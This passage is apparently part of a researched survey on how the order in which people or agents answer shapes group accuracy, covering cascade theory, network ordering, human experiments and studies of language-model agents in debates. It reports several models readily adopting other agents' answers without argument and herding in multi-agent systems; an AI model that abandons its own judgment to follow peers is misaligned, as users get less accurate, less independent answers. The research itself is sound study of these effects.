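These agents eventually learn the truth, but a large group learns little faster than a small one. If signals are normally distributed, any number of agents who see only each other's actions learn more slowly in the long run than four agents who share their signals. In a group of 100, the actions therefore convey at most 4% of the private information. Other signal distributions have a similar limit, but the equivalent number of agents may not be four.

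Harel and colleagues call the cause "rational groupthink". If the agents agree on a wrong action early on, each takes the others' continued agreement as evidence for it. Typically, all of them soon have private evidence for the right action, but a long time may pass before anyone acts on it. In an ordinary cascade, by contrast, only some agents have contrary evidence.

*The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) explains why adding agents doesn't help. If actions became very informative, agents would follow them and ignore their own private signals, so the actions would stop revealing new information. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) extends the limit to agents who see only their neighbours and plan ahead, for example by acting against their own evidence to find out what others know.

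The first simultaneous round is therefore especially valuable. Harel and colleagues consider larger and larger groups while holding the total evidence per round fixed. As the group grows, an agent's chance of being right in any later round approaches what it would have been if the agent had seen only the others' first actions.

### Order on a network

*Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2014) studies simpler agents that copy the majority of their neighbours and follow their own signal in a tie. If everyone sees everyone else and all declare their signals before anyone updates, the group adopts the majority answer, which is wrong 7.8% of the time with eleven agents and 70% accurate signals. After the declarations, the result is the same whether the agents update together or in turn. If the correct side leads by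 six to five, each correct agent sees a tie among the others and keeps its answer, while each wrong agent sees a majority against it and switches.

Suppose instead that everyone starts silent and randomly chosen agents wake one at a time. The second agent to wake sees a single opinion and copies it, and so does everyone after. The group is then wrong whenever the first speaker is, which is 30% of the time.

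Fewer links can help silent agents, because more of them speak before hearing from others. On a star, many of the outer agents usually speak before the hub, and they can't see each other. The hub then adopts their majority view, and the outer agents copy it. As the star grows, the chance that everyone ends up right approaches 1. Feldman and colleagues prove the same for networks that limit how many neighbours any agent has and have no large part that is poorly connected to the rest. A low average number of links isn't enough, because one large, fully connected cluster can spread its first speaker's mistake to most of the network.

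Mohan and Prałat (2023), in *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs*, found a similar contrast in networks that link each pair of agents with the same probability, p. If p shrinks as the network grows but stays large enough to keep the network connected, everyone almost certainly ends up right. Unless the network is barely connected, this happens as soon as the last silent agent speaks. With 1,000 agents, that takes roughly 6,900 single updates, or about seven per agent. If p stays fixed instead, the chance that everyone ends up wrong is at least (1 − a)p^(1/p), where a is the accuracy of the signals. For 70% accurate signals, this lower bound is 7.5% at p = ½ but about three in a hundred billion at p = 0.1, so it is little help in judging how sparse a real network needs to be.

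Agents on sparse networks do worse if they can't revise their answers. *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network* (Lu, Chong and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that each decide once, after seeing the choices of any neighbours that went earlier. If every agent has four neighbours and the order is random, each agent has a one in five chance of going before all its neighbours. On average, a fifth of the agents therefore decide alone, and 30% of those are wrong, so at least 6% of all agents err on average, however large the network. Feldman's agents can succeed on such networks because those who spoke early can later change their answers.

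A carefully chosen order can often solve the problem of too little information. Lu and colleagues look for an agent with many neighbours who aren't linked to each other. These neighbours decide first, using only their own evidence. The well-connected agent then sees their choices, which makes its answer very likely to be right, and that answer spreads through the rest of the network. They prove that such an order exists for most random networks that are neither extremely sparse nor almost fully connected. One also exists for networks where each new agent links to a few existing ones and tends to pick popular ones, although neither a random order nor the order of arrival works there. No order prevents cascades when every agent sees every other agent.

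In some networks, nearly all agents learn even when they decide in a random order. Lu and colleagues describe one from earlier work, in which every ordinary agent is linked to every member of a small group of "celebrities" but not to other ordinary agents. With 10,000 ordinary agents and 100 celebrities, about 100 ordinary agents decide before the first celebrity, on average. That celebrity can usually combine enough independent choices to be almost certainly right, and the remaining agents follow it.

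Chosen orders can be fragile. *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (Guo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that works only if private signals are less than about 79% accurate. One early agent influences many intermediaries, and a later agent reads all of their answers. Below that accuracy, the intermediaries sometimes act on other evidence, so the later agent can combine many independent clues. Above it, the early agent is so reliable that every intermediary copies it, and any mistake it makes spreads to the rest of the network. More accurate signals therefore make the group perform worse, even though the links and the order stay the same.

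Guo and colleagues prove that if a network works when agents decide in a random order, it can still work after a limited number of agents and links are added or removed. They also report that finding out whether a network has a good decision order is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every network.

### When agents choose their own moment

Agents that can choose when to decide have a reason to wait. In the cascade model with coin flips, the first two agents are right 70% of the time, while the third is right 74.2% of the time because it can learn from their decisions. An agent would therefore prefer to go third if the gain of 4.2 percentage points outweighed the harm from the delay. But if every agent waits, none of them has any earlier decisions to learn from.

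Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the agent with the most accurate signal will tend to go first, because it has the least to gain from waiting. Everyone else then copies it immediately, so voluntary timing can produce the order that wastes the most evidence. Timing is harder to predict in voting. Dekel and Piccione show that if voters can choose when to vote, any schedule is consistent with rational behavior, because they can all vote as they would have in a simultaneous vote.

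Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale modelled the decision to wait in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994). Only some players have the chance to invest, and the more who do, the better the investment is likely to be, so each investment is good news for those still waiting. In equilibrium, players who are undecided between investing and waiting invest with a probability that makes the expected benefit of more news equal to the loss from delay. In larger groups, each player is less likely to move early, so beyond a certain size, adding players doesn't make news arrive faster. If nobody invests, players take this as bad news, and investment can stop for good even when enough of them have the opportunity to make it worthwhile.

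## What do experiments with people show about order?

In experiments, changing the order in which people answer can change what their group decides, but people don't behave quite like the agents in the cascade model. They often keep to their own evidence when they would do better by copying others, which makes herds less likely. They also tend to count the same evidence again when it reaches them through several people, which can make a group far too confident. The schedule strongly affects how much harm this double counting does.

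### Do people follow others too little?

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the cascade model into a game. The experimenters drew balls from one of two urns without revealing which. Each participant privately saw one draw and then publicly guessed the urn, knowing all the earlier guesses. A correct guess earned money. When the early guesses leaned far enough one way to outweigh a contrary draw, a cascade usually followed.

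People may not have copied for the reasons the model gives. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) tested this and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than correct use of the odds.

The most informative cases are those in which copying others would earn a person more but their own signal points the other way. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments to study them. To maximize earnings, a person would abandon their signal once it was more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds against the signal were above 2 to 1. When copying against their own signal was the better choice, participants did it just 44% of the time.

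Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, confirmed the bias but found it was smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that occurred, although the experimenters had told the participants the true accuracy. With few draws, such estimates can make a sensible choice look like a mistake. In one test, simulated players who made the better choice 88% of the time in these situations appeared to make it only 61% of the time.

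Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true accuracies to analyze 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of them from the same experiments. People copied in 60% of the cases in which they should have. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid. They followed their own signal 92% of the time when it was the better guide, and switched to copying at odds of about 1.6 to 1. In another experiment by the same three researchers, with almost 20,000 observations, the bias nearly disappeared.

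A mild bias of this kind hurts the person who has it but can help those who come later, because it continues to give them new evidence. The benefit depends on whether later people can tell independent choices from copied ones.

### One at a time or four at a time

*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) tested this by changing only the schedule. In the experiment, 168 students at University College London played in groups of 12. On each turn, a player privately saw the number of heads minus tails in 100 simulated coin flips. The player then estimated the sum of their own result and all results from earlier periods, earning more for a closer estimate. Everyone could see all the estimates from earlier periods.

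Half the students moved one at a time for 24 periods, and the others moved four at a time for six periods, so each player moved twice per game under either schedule. The researchers collected 21 games of each kind.

When players move one at a time, the last entry already contains all the earlier evidence, so the next player only has to add their own number to it. About 75% did this. Because the other 25% had made different entries, only 17% of the entries after the third period were exactly right. Players still earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else. In one game, several players added up all the earlier entries instead of using only the last one, and the entries passed 1,800 before later players brought them back near zero.

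The problem is harder when players move four at a time. Let S₁ be the sum of the first four players' signals and S₂ the sum of the next four. In period 2, each player should enter S₁ plus their own signal, so the four entries add up to 4S₁ + S₂. A player in period 3 who adds them up counts S₁ four times. To correct for this, the player should subtract three times the total of the period 1 entries, which leaves S₁ + S₂.

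Players did some subtraction of this kind about 35% of the time in period 3 and 10% of the time in later periods. If nobody subtracts and every player adds all the visible entries to their own signal, each signal from period 1 has a weight of 5 in period 3, 25 in period 4 and 625 in period 6. The real players did better, but most games still ended with estimates ten times too far from zero. On average, players would have earned more by reporting only their own signal.

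The schedule with more simultaneous moves therefore did worse, even though its first four entries were independent. The errors arose later, when each player read several entries that all contained those four signals. Eyster and colleagues caution that adding up numbers may differ from judging real opinions. People might be more careful with real opinions, or find the overlap even harder to notice.

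*An Experiment on Network Density* (2019) provides similar evidence from 130 sparse and 130 dense networks. People decided in turn, and those in the dense networks could see more of the earlier choices. In the sparse networks, the last eight people were 12.6% more accurate than people deciding alone, compared with only 5.7% in the dense ones. Early choices reach later people by more routes in a dense network, so people who ignore the overlap make larger mistakes there.

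### Answering in turn or separately

Overlapping evidence is harmless if nobody sees anyone else's answer. Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, compared independent answering with a sequential schedule, in which people saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. In eight laboratory sessions, groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions, such as which of two shapes had the larger area.

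On the 25 questions that most people got right alone, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases when people answered separately and in 160 of 200 when they saw the tally. Answering separately produced more correct majorities in seven of the eight sessions and the same number in the other.

The individual votes, however, were more accurate with the tally than without it. The cascade model shows how both can be true. With 70% accurate signals and agents who follow their own signal in a tie, someone late in a long line is right 84.5% of the time. The line's majority does no better, whereas the majority of eleven independent voters is right 92.2% of the time. Copying makes each person wrong less often, but people who copy tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes no longer correct one another.

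Early mistakes had more time to disappear in online groups of 100. According to Frey and van de Rijt, these groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but showed no tendency to correct wrong majorities on difficult ones.

Their model suggests why difficulty matters. Let d be the chance that a person working alone gets a question wrong, p the share of votes so far that are right, and s the strength of social influence. The next voter is right with probability

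1/(1 + (d/(1 − d))·e^(s(1 − 2p))).

With s = 3 and d = 0.2, the group ends with nearly everyone right, even after a bad start. With d = 0.4, it can settle with more than 95% of votes right or only 19%, depending on the early votes.

Frey and van de Rijt measured weaker influence than in this example. Their estimates correspond to an average s of about 1.2 among the first 50 voters and 1.9 among the last 50. In the model, a wrong majority can last forever only if s is above 2, so some of the groups might have recovered after many more votes. This comparison is rough because people differed widely in how much they followed the tally.

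Seeing earlier votes can help when most people would be wrong alone. On such questions, a large group voting separately is almost certain to choose the wrong answer, so anything that disturbs the vote can only improve the result. The 100-person groups had correct majorities on 30% of these questions when they saw the tally and 9% when they didn't. In the laboratory, the figures were 57.5% and 35%, but with only five such questions per session, the difference could be due to chance. Online groups of 15 did about equally well either way.

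### Voting in turn on a shared decision

Under Dekel and Piccione's theorem, voters have a reason to use their own evidence even when they vote in turn, because a vote matters only if it changes the result. The experiment in *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing of Voting Mechanisms* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2007) is a useful test of this because every group member earned the same reward from the group's decision. However, the experiment also made voting costly and let people abstain, which the theorem doesn't cover.

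The 69 participants played 40 rounds each in randomly changing groups of three. Each member privately drew a ball that pointed to the correct jar, out of two, 75% of the time. Every member received 50 cents if the group chose correctly and 10 cents if it didn't. Voting cost either 2 or 8 cents, and ties were broken at random. The table compares each group's decisions with those it would have made if all three members had voted for the jar their ball pointed to, counting a tie as half a match.

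| Cost of a vote | Schedule | Matching decisions | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 cents | Simultaneous | 80% | 24% |
| 2 cents | Sequential | 85% | 16% |
| 8 cents | Simultaneous | 73% | 34% |
| 8 cents | Sequential | 77% | 19% |

Sequential groups did slightly better at both prices, though the differences were statistically clear only when all three signals agreed. Voting in turn helped people avoid ties. When they voted at the same time, they had to guess whether others would vote, and sometimes too few did.

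Battaglini and colleagues found almost no herding. Only 27 of 1,860 sequential votes went against the voter's own signal. A third voter whose signal could no longer affect the result abstained in 270 of 283 cases. Abstaining saved the cost of voting, which gave later voters an advantage. On average, the third voter earned 0.77 cents more per round than the first when voting cost 2 cents and 1.90 cents more when it cost 8 cents.

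These results don't contradict those of Frey and van de Rijt. With three voters, a cascade can't grow very long, and abstaining cost less than copying. People who must answer every question can't show that they have nothing to add, so a copied answer looks the same as an independent one.

Incentives to conform can bring herding back. Battaglini and colleagues report that Hung and Plott saw people follow the crowd in sequential votes when the experimenters paid them for agreeing. They also report that later voters in Morton and Williams's experiments (*Information Asymmetries and Simultaneous versus Sequential Voting*) sometimes learned about the candidates from earlier votes and so made better-informed choices.

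### The Music Lab

Questions of taste have no correct answer to compare a herd's choice with, so the Music Lab experiment ran the same market several times. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) divided 14,341 participants among separate "worlds" on a website. Every world offered the same 48 songs by unknown bands, which participants could listen to and download.

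The two experiments each had eight social worlds and one independent world. People in a social world saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Those in the independent world saw no counts, so their downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. If popularity depended only on appeal, the same songs should have succeeded in every world.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, across all pairs of worlds and all songs. It was higher in the social worlds than in the independent one, and downloads there were more concentrated on a few hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

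The first experiment arranged the songs at random in a grid, and the second listed them from most to least downloaded. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second. However, the list both made popularity more visible and put popular songs where people looked first. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that the human participants strongly favoured certain positions on the page. Presentation order may therefore account for part of the apparent social influence.

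That paper mainly repeats the design with language models, but it also reanalyses the original human data. In the second experiment, but not the first, the downloads of the first 30 people in a world predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Early choices therefore mattered more when they also determined where songs appeared.

Popularity in the social worlds moved back toward independent appeal over time. Arnout van de Rijt showed this in a 2022 reanalysis by splitting each social world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlating the ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent world. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the calculation.

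| Arrangement of songs | Correlation, first half | Correlation, second half | Worlds that moved closer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random grid | 0.633 | 0.773 | 8 of 8 |
| Ordered by downloads | 0.575 | 0.660 | 7 of 8 |

In 15 of the 16 social worlds, later listeners' choices were closer to the songs' independent appeal than earlier listeners' choices were. Many songs that led early were probably ahead by luck, and listeners who tried them could still decide not to download them. That makes it easier to recover from a lucky early lead than in an urn game, where each person has one ball and no way to check the answer. The recovery was slower or weaker in the ordered list, where unpopular songs were also harder to find.

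In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false initial popularity by inverting the true popularity ranking of songs in a market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

A much smaller influence can also start herding. In a randomised experiment that Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published in 2013, a news site added a single artificial positive vote to some new comments. This made the next reader 32% more likely to vote positively and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. The site chose the comments at random, so their quality can't explain the difference. Readers tended to correct artificial negative votes, so the effect of the first vote depended on its direction.

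Hashemi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Michael Macy and others in which a party's supporters could take different sides of the same policy issue in different runs, depending on what the first participants chose.

### Does exchanging estimates make a crowd less wise?

In the experiments described so far, the social groups had no independent first round. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) included one in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. People gave numerical answers to factual questions and could then revise them after learning others' answers. The estimates became less diverse, but the crowd didn't become more accurate. Later experiments found that exchange between people improved group decisions, which seems to contradict this.

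Part of the conflict comes from treating a loss of diversity as a loss of accuracy. Suppose three people estimate a quantity as 60, 90 and 150 when the true value is 90. Their mean is 100. If each moves halfway toward it, their estimates become 80, 95 and 125. This halves the spread and reduces the average individual error from 30 to about 17, but the crowd's error is still 10 because the mean hasn't moved.

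Exchanging answers improves the mean if people nearer the truth move less. If the person at 90 stays put while the others move halfway, the mean falls to 98.3. The mean gets worse if the most stubborn or influential person is badly wrong. Lower diversity can still mislead anyone who judges an answer by how closely people agree, because they agree more closely after the exchange even though their answer may be no better.

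A few large revisions can shift a group's average, but the winner of a vote stays the same if everyone simply moves toward the majority. A vote improves only if enough people with the wrong answer switch and those with the right answer keep it. *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* finds a benefit from social influence in simulated votes. This result comes from a computer model, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish that people behave this way.

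The schedule also differs between the experiments. Frey and van de Rijt point out that social information improved votes in studies where everyone voted independently before seeing the others' votes. In their own sequential groups, most people never gave an independent answer, so an early mistake could shape the evidence that later voters saw. Lorenz and colleagues' participants answered independently first, so their result is about revising numerical estimates and provides little evidence about speaking in turn.

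An independent first round doesn't protect a group from a question that misleads most people in the same way. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people took part in a version of the Delphi method, in which group members revise their answers after seeing those of others. They influenced one another substantially even when they could have worked out the answer by logic, and groups often answered incorrectly when a question suggested one compelling but false answer. Most of the learning came from people who had said they were undecided. A schedule that forces everyone to pick an answer in the first round would hide which people are undecided.

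## Does it matter which language-model agent speaks first?

When language-model agents answer in turn, the first to speak usually has more influence on the group's answer than it would if it spoke later, and this can change how often the group is right. The effect varies widely between models, and some don't follow the first speaker at all. If the agents all answer before reading one another's answers, the answer they read last can have the advantage instead.

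### A strong agent among weak ones

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) compared two speaking orders for the same three agents. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one of a stronger model. The strong agent spoke either before both weak agents or after them. The agents kept the same order for four rounds, each seeing everything said so far, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer.

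The weaker models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and Ministral 14B. Each was paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with Gemini 3 Flash, which gives ten combinations. Every team answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SuperGPQA and AQuA-RAT.

To measure influence, the researchers also asked each model to answer alone. They then looked at the questions, about 45% of the total, on which the strong and weak models disagreed and the team settled on one of their two answers. The strong agent's influence is the share of these questions on which the team chose its answer.

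| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong agent's influence | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Team accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

On average, the strong models were right 62.3% of the time when working alone, and the weak ones 41.3%. Teams did better than their strongest member whichever order the agents spoke in. The strong agent won most disagreements even when it spoke last, although the weak agents had two of the three votes.

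The strong agent had 21 points less influence when it spoke last, but the team's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. This is partly because influence is measured on fewer than half of the questions, and partly because adopting the strong agent's answer doesn't help when the weak agents are right or both sides are wrong. The effect of order on influence shrank by about four points for every ten-point increase in the gap between the models' solo accuracy.

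The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going first. A strong agent that speaks last reads both weak agents' answers before giving its own. The second weak agent has already read the first one's answer, so the strong agent may face a united majority, whereas a strong agent that speaks first faces no opposition until the second round. Placing the strong agent between the two weak ones would help separate these effects, but Xu and colleagues tested it only in the first and last positions.

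In the cascade model, when agents are nearly equal in accuracy and each decides once, letting the most accurate agent go first can leave the other agents' evidence unused. That order worked better here, probably because the strong models were much more accurate than the others and the agents could revise their answers over four rounds.

Xu and colleagues then changed the personality prompt of a strong agent that speaks last to try to restore its influence. Making it less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points, to 68.4%, and team accuracy by 1.6 points, to 68.1%. This recovered a little under half of the lost influence and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making it more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points and team accuracy by 5.1 points.

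Giving the strong agent more influence didn't always help the team. When the researchers also made the weak agents more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose further, to 71.4%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The weak agents apparently make useful contributions, some of which the team loses if they give in too easily.

Order can also matter when all the agents are copies of one model with different roles. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate consider 5,760 invented credit applications in turn. The last agent made the decision. They tried all 24 orders. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. With Llama 3.2 3B, approval rates ranged from 67% to above 95% depending on the order.

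Figures from Bajaj and colleagues suggest that such effects weaken as models get larger, although the researchers argue the opposite. The range was 14 points for models with about 70 billion parameters. The paper gives wider ranges elsewhere, but these are also smaller for large models (at least 21 points) than for small ones (59 points). Agents built on the large models did agree with one another more than 99.9% of the time. They may have been deferring to one another, but copies of a capable model might also agree without seeing each other's answers.

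### Stubborn in parallel, compliant in turn

The same model can hold firmly to its answer under one schedule and readily adopt other models' answers under another. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, found this using 1,000 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole", where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose among five verdicts, including that the writer was at fault, that everyone was, or that nobody was. They debated for up to four rounds and stopped as soon as they agreed.

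In parallel debates over 1,000 dilemmas, two models gave their first verdicts independently and then read each other's before every later round. GPT-4.1 and Claude initially disagreed on 339 dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict on 282 of the 1,000, and GPT-4.1 on 31. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of the 1,000, and GPT-4.1 on six.

GPT-4.1 became much more compliant when the models took turns. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of their debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with 66% when both answered independently. GPT-4.1 therefore often adopted verdicts it wouldn't have given alone.

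With GPT-4.1 first, only 40% of the debates ended in the first round, well below the independent figure. Claude apparently disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after reading its verdict than when answering alone. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once and used a different description of the debate format for each schedule, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Still, the result is a clear exception to the idea that a second speaker follows the first.

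To separate stubbornness from compliance, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a model that gives each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α·(1 if the agent chose v in the previous round, otherwise 0) + γ_prev·(times v was chosen in earlier rounds) + γ_within·(agents that have already chosen v in this round).

Here θ is the agent's general preference for verdict v, and φ is how well v suits the dilemma. The probability of choosing a verdict is proportional to e raised to its score. The coefficient α measures inertia, the agent's tendency to repeat its last verdict, and γ_within measures within-round conformity, its tendency to follow agents that have just spoken. Raising e to either coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that tendency multiplies the odds of choosing v.

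| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Within-round conformity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

The inertia ratio of 8.31 means that having chosen a verdict in the previous round multiplies GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it again by 8.31. The within-round ratio of 9.20 means that each agent that has already chosen a verdict in the current round multiplies GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.20. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a verdict 20% of the time, hearing one agent give it first raises the probability to 70%, whereas Claude's probability barely changes.

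With these numbers, GPT-4.1 can adopt the other agent's verdict when it speaks second but keep its own in a parallel debate, even if its initial preference is the same. Suppose it finds verdict Y twice as likely as verdict X. If it speaks second and the first speaker has just chosen X, that choice multiplies the odds of X by 9.20, making them 4.6 to 1 in favour of X. Now suppose it has already chosen Y in a parallel debate and learns that the other agent chose X. Inertia multiplies the odds of Y by 8.31, while the other agent's verdict multiplies those of X by only 1.30, so the odds are about 13 to 1 in favour of Y.

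Much of the evidence behind the within-round figure comes from agents that hadn't yet given a verdict of their own, because many of the turn-taking debates ended in the first round. GPT-4.1 might conform less to a verdict from the same round once it has already given one itself.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1 but showed no within-round conformity. Its coefficient of −0.698 means that an earlier speaker's verdict roughly halved the model's odds of choosing the same one. Language models, including those with high inertia, therefore do not all agree with earlier speakers at a high rate.

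The effect of position also depended on which model spoke next. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last in three-way debates, the group decided that the writer was not at fault in more than 70% of dilemmas, which was GPT-4.1's usual verdict. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### Following an answer or an argument

An agent may agree with an earlier speaker because the argument convinced it or just because it saw the answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered MMLU-Pro questions independently. Each agent then answered again on 1,040 questions where they had disagreed, under three separate conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

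In a check where agents answered again without seeing anything new, they changed 37% of their answers. Without this check, many of those changes would have looked like social influence. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same in the check, 960 switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw only peers' answers, and another 487 switched only when it also saw their reasoning. About two thirds of these switches therefore happened without the agent seeing any reasoning.

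| What led to the switch | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Also seeing their reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Switches that required an argument were no more likely to be improvements than switches after seeing bare answers. They corrected 146 answers and spoiled 166, while switches after bare answers corrected slightly more answers than they spoiled. Some switches in both rows are probably random, because an answer that repeats once may still be unstable. In a check on GPQA Diamond, three identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of pairs.

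Reading each other's arguments didn't make the majority more accurate either. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time both when agents reconsidered alone and when they read each other's reasoning, though reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens. Hao and colleagues warn that models differ in how often they change their answers. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it had nothing new to read, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

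These agents had all answered before seeing their peers' answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the first speaker's advantage comes from argument. To find out, a researcher could show the second speaker only the first speaker's answer in some debates, and both the answer and the reasoning in others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen, like Xu and colleagues, always included the reasoning.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen's parallel debates provide indirect evidence of persuasion. They used another model to identify the values each agent appealed to, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. When agents that had disagreed reached a consensus, the overlap in their values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they didn't. Persuasion could explain this, but an agent that simply adopts another's verdict may also copy the reasons given for it.

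### Where a viewpoint stands in the prompt

The order in which agents read each other's answers can affect them even after they have given their own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied this presentation order in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (AAAI, 2026). In their main comparison, ten agents solved a problem independently, then each read a list of the others' solutions and answered again. All the agents revised at the same time, so none spoke first in the way one did in the earlier experiments.

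The researchers compared a fixed list order with one that they shuffled before each debate. In 20 repeated runs with two small Qwen2.5 models, accuracy didn't differ significantly, although agents in the fixed order agreed more closely. This doesn't show that position is unimportant, because a fixed order unrelated to which answers are right is effectively one random order and should help and harm about equally often.

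When Zhang and colleagues put the correct solutions at the end of the list, accuracy rose, sometimes by a lot. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the ordinary fixed order and with correct solutions last, for five of the nine models they tested.

| Model | Logical deduction, fixed → correct last | Geometric shapes, fixed → correct last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2 → 64.0 | 25.2 → 48.0 |
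| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.0 → 89.6 | 65.2 → 89.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 → 90.4 | 72.2 → 76.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 94.0 → 94.0 | 65.2 → 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.6 → 99.6 | 79.6 → 81.6 |

The other four were GLM-4-Flash, GLM-4-FlashX, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen-Turbo. The most accurate models gained little or nothing. They had almost no room to improve on logical deduction, but they did have room on geometric shapes, so a ceiling on the scores can't be the only reason.

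Another test shows that late placement helps wrong answers too. For three questions, the researchers collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions from Qwen2.5-7B. They listed all the solutions of one kind first, then gradually added the others after them. Adding about 20 was enough to shift accuracy by 50%, and with all 80 in the list, the model tended to favour whichever kind came last. Three questions are a small sample, but the full list had the same content in both orders, so only position could explain the difference.

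Putting the correct solutions last requires knowing which ones are correct. Zhang and colleagues instead used support from other agents as a proxy, putting the most supported solutions last. This raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points, though usually by less than four. This ordering would presumably also strengthen a wrong majority.

Some evidence seems to favour the start of the list instead. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that small models often adopted the answer of the peer listed first. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen agents did so 79.1% of the time and adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time. But the first peer was also the most confident, and its answer was probably often the majority's, so the experiment can't show that being listed first caused agents to adopt its answer.

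Position may also have little effect. Hao and colleagues found that the order of peers hardly changed their results for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. This doesn't contradict the larger effects that Zhang and colleagues found, because Hao and colleagues measured how often agents changed their answers, and the order of peers wasn't linked to which answers were correct.

### How early speakers and late viewpoints can both win

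The agent that went first had the advantage in the first-speaker study, while the viewpoint that came last had it in the AAAI study. Xu and colleagues changed when agents spoke, which changed what the later agents wrote, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed only the order of finished viewpoints in a list. Xu and colleagues make this distinction themselves. The rest of the explanation here is an interpretation that fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it directly.

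The same rule can favor either the first answer or the last, depending on the schedule. Suppose three agents would answer X, Y and Z on their own, but any agent that has read other answers adopts the last one it read. If they speak in turn, the first says X and the other two repeat it, so the group settles on the first speaker's answer even though each agent copies only the most recent one. If all three instead answer independently and a fourth agent then reads X, Y and Z in that order, it chooses Z.

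A preference for recent messages can strengthen the first speaker's advantage, because those messages may already repeat what the first speaker said. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by collecting each agent's viewpoint before any agent had read another's.

Whether an agent already has an answer probably also matters. In turn-taking debates, only the first speaker answers before reading anyone else, and the others have no previous answer to defend. GPT-4.1 readily followed others when it had not yet answered, but rarely gave up a verdict it had already stated. The averaging agents described earlier all start with an opinion, which is why updating late gives an agent more weight.

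However, an agent that has already given an answer can still be swayed. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study had all answered independently first, and the smaller models still followed viewpoints presented late. A previous answer seems to help an agent resist influence only to the extent that the model has some reason to trust that answer.

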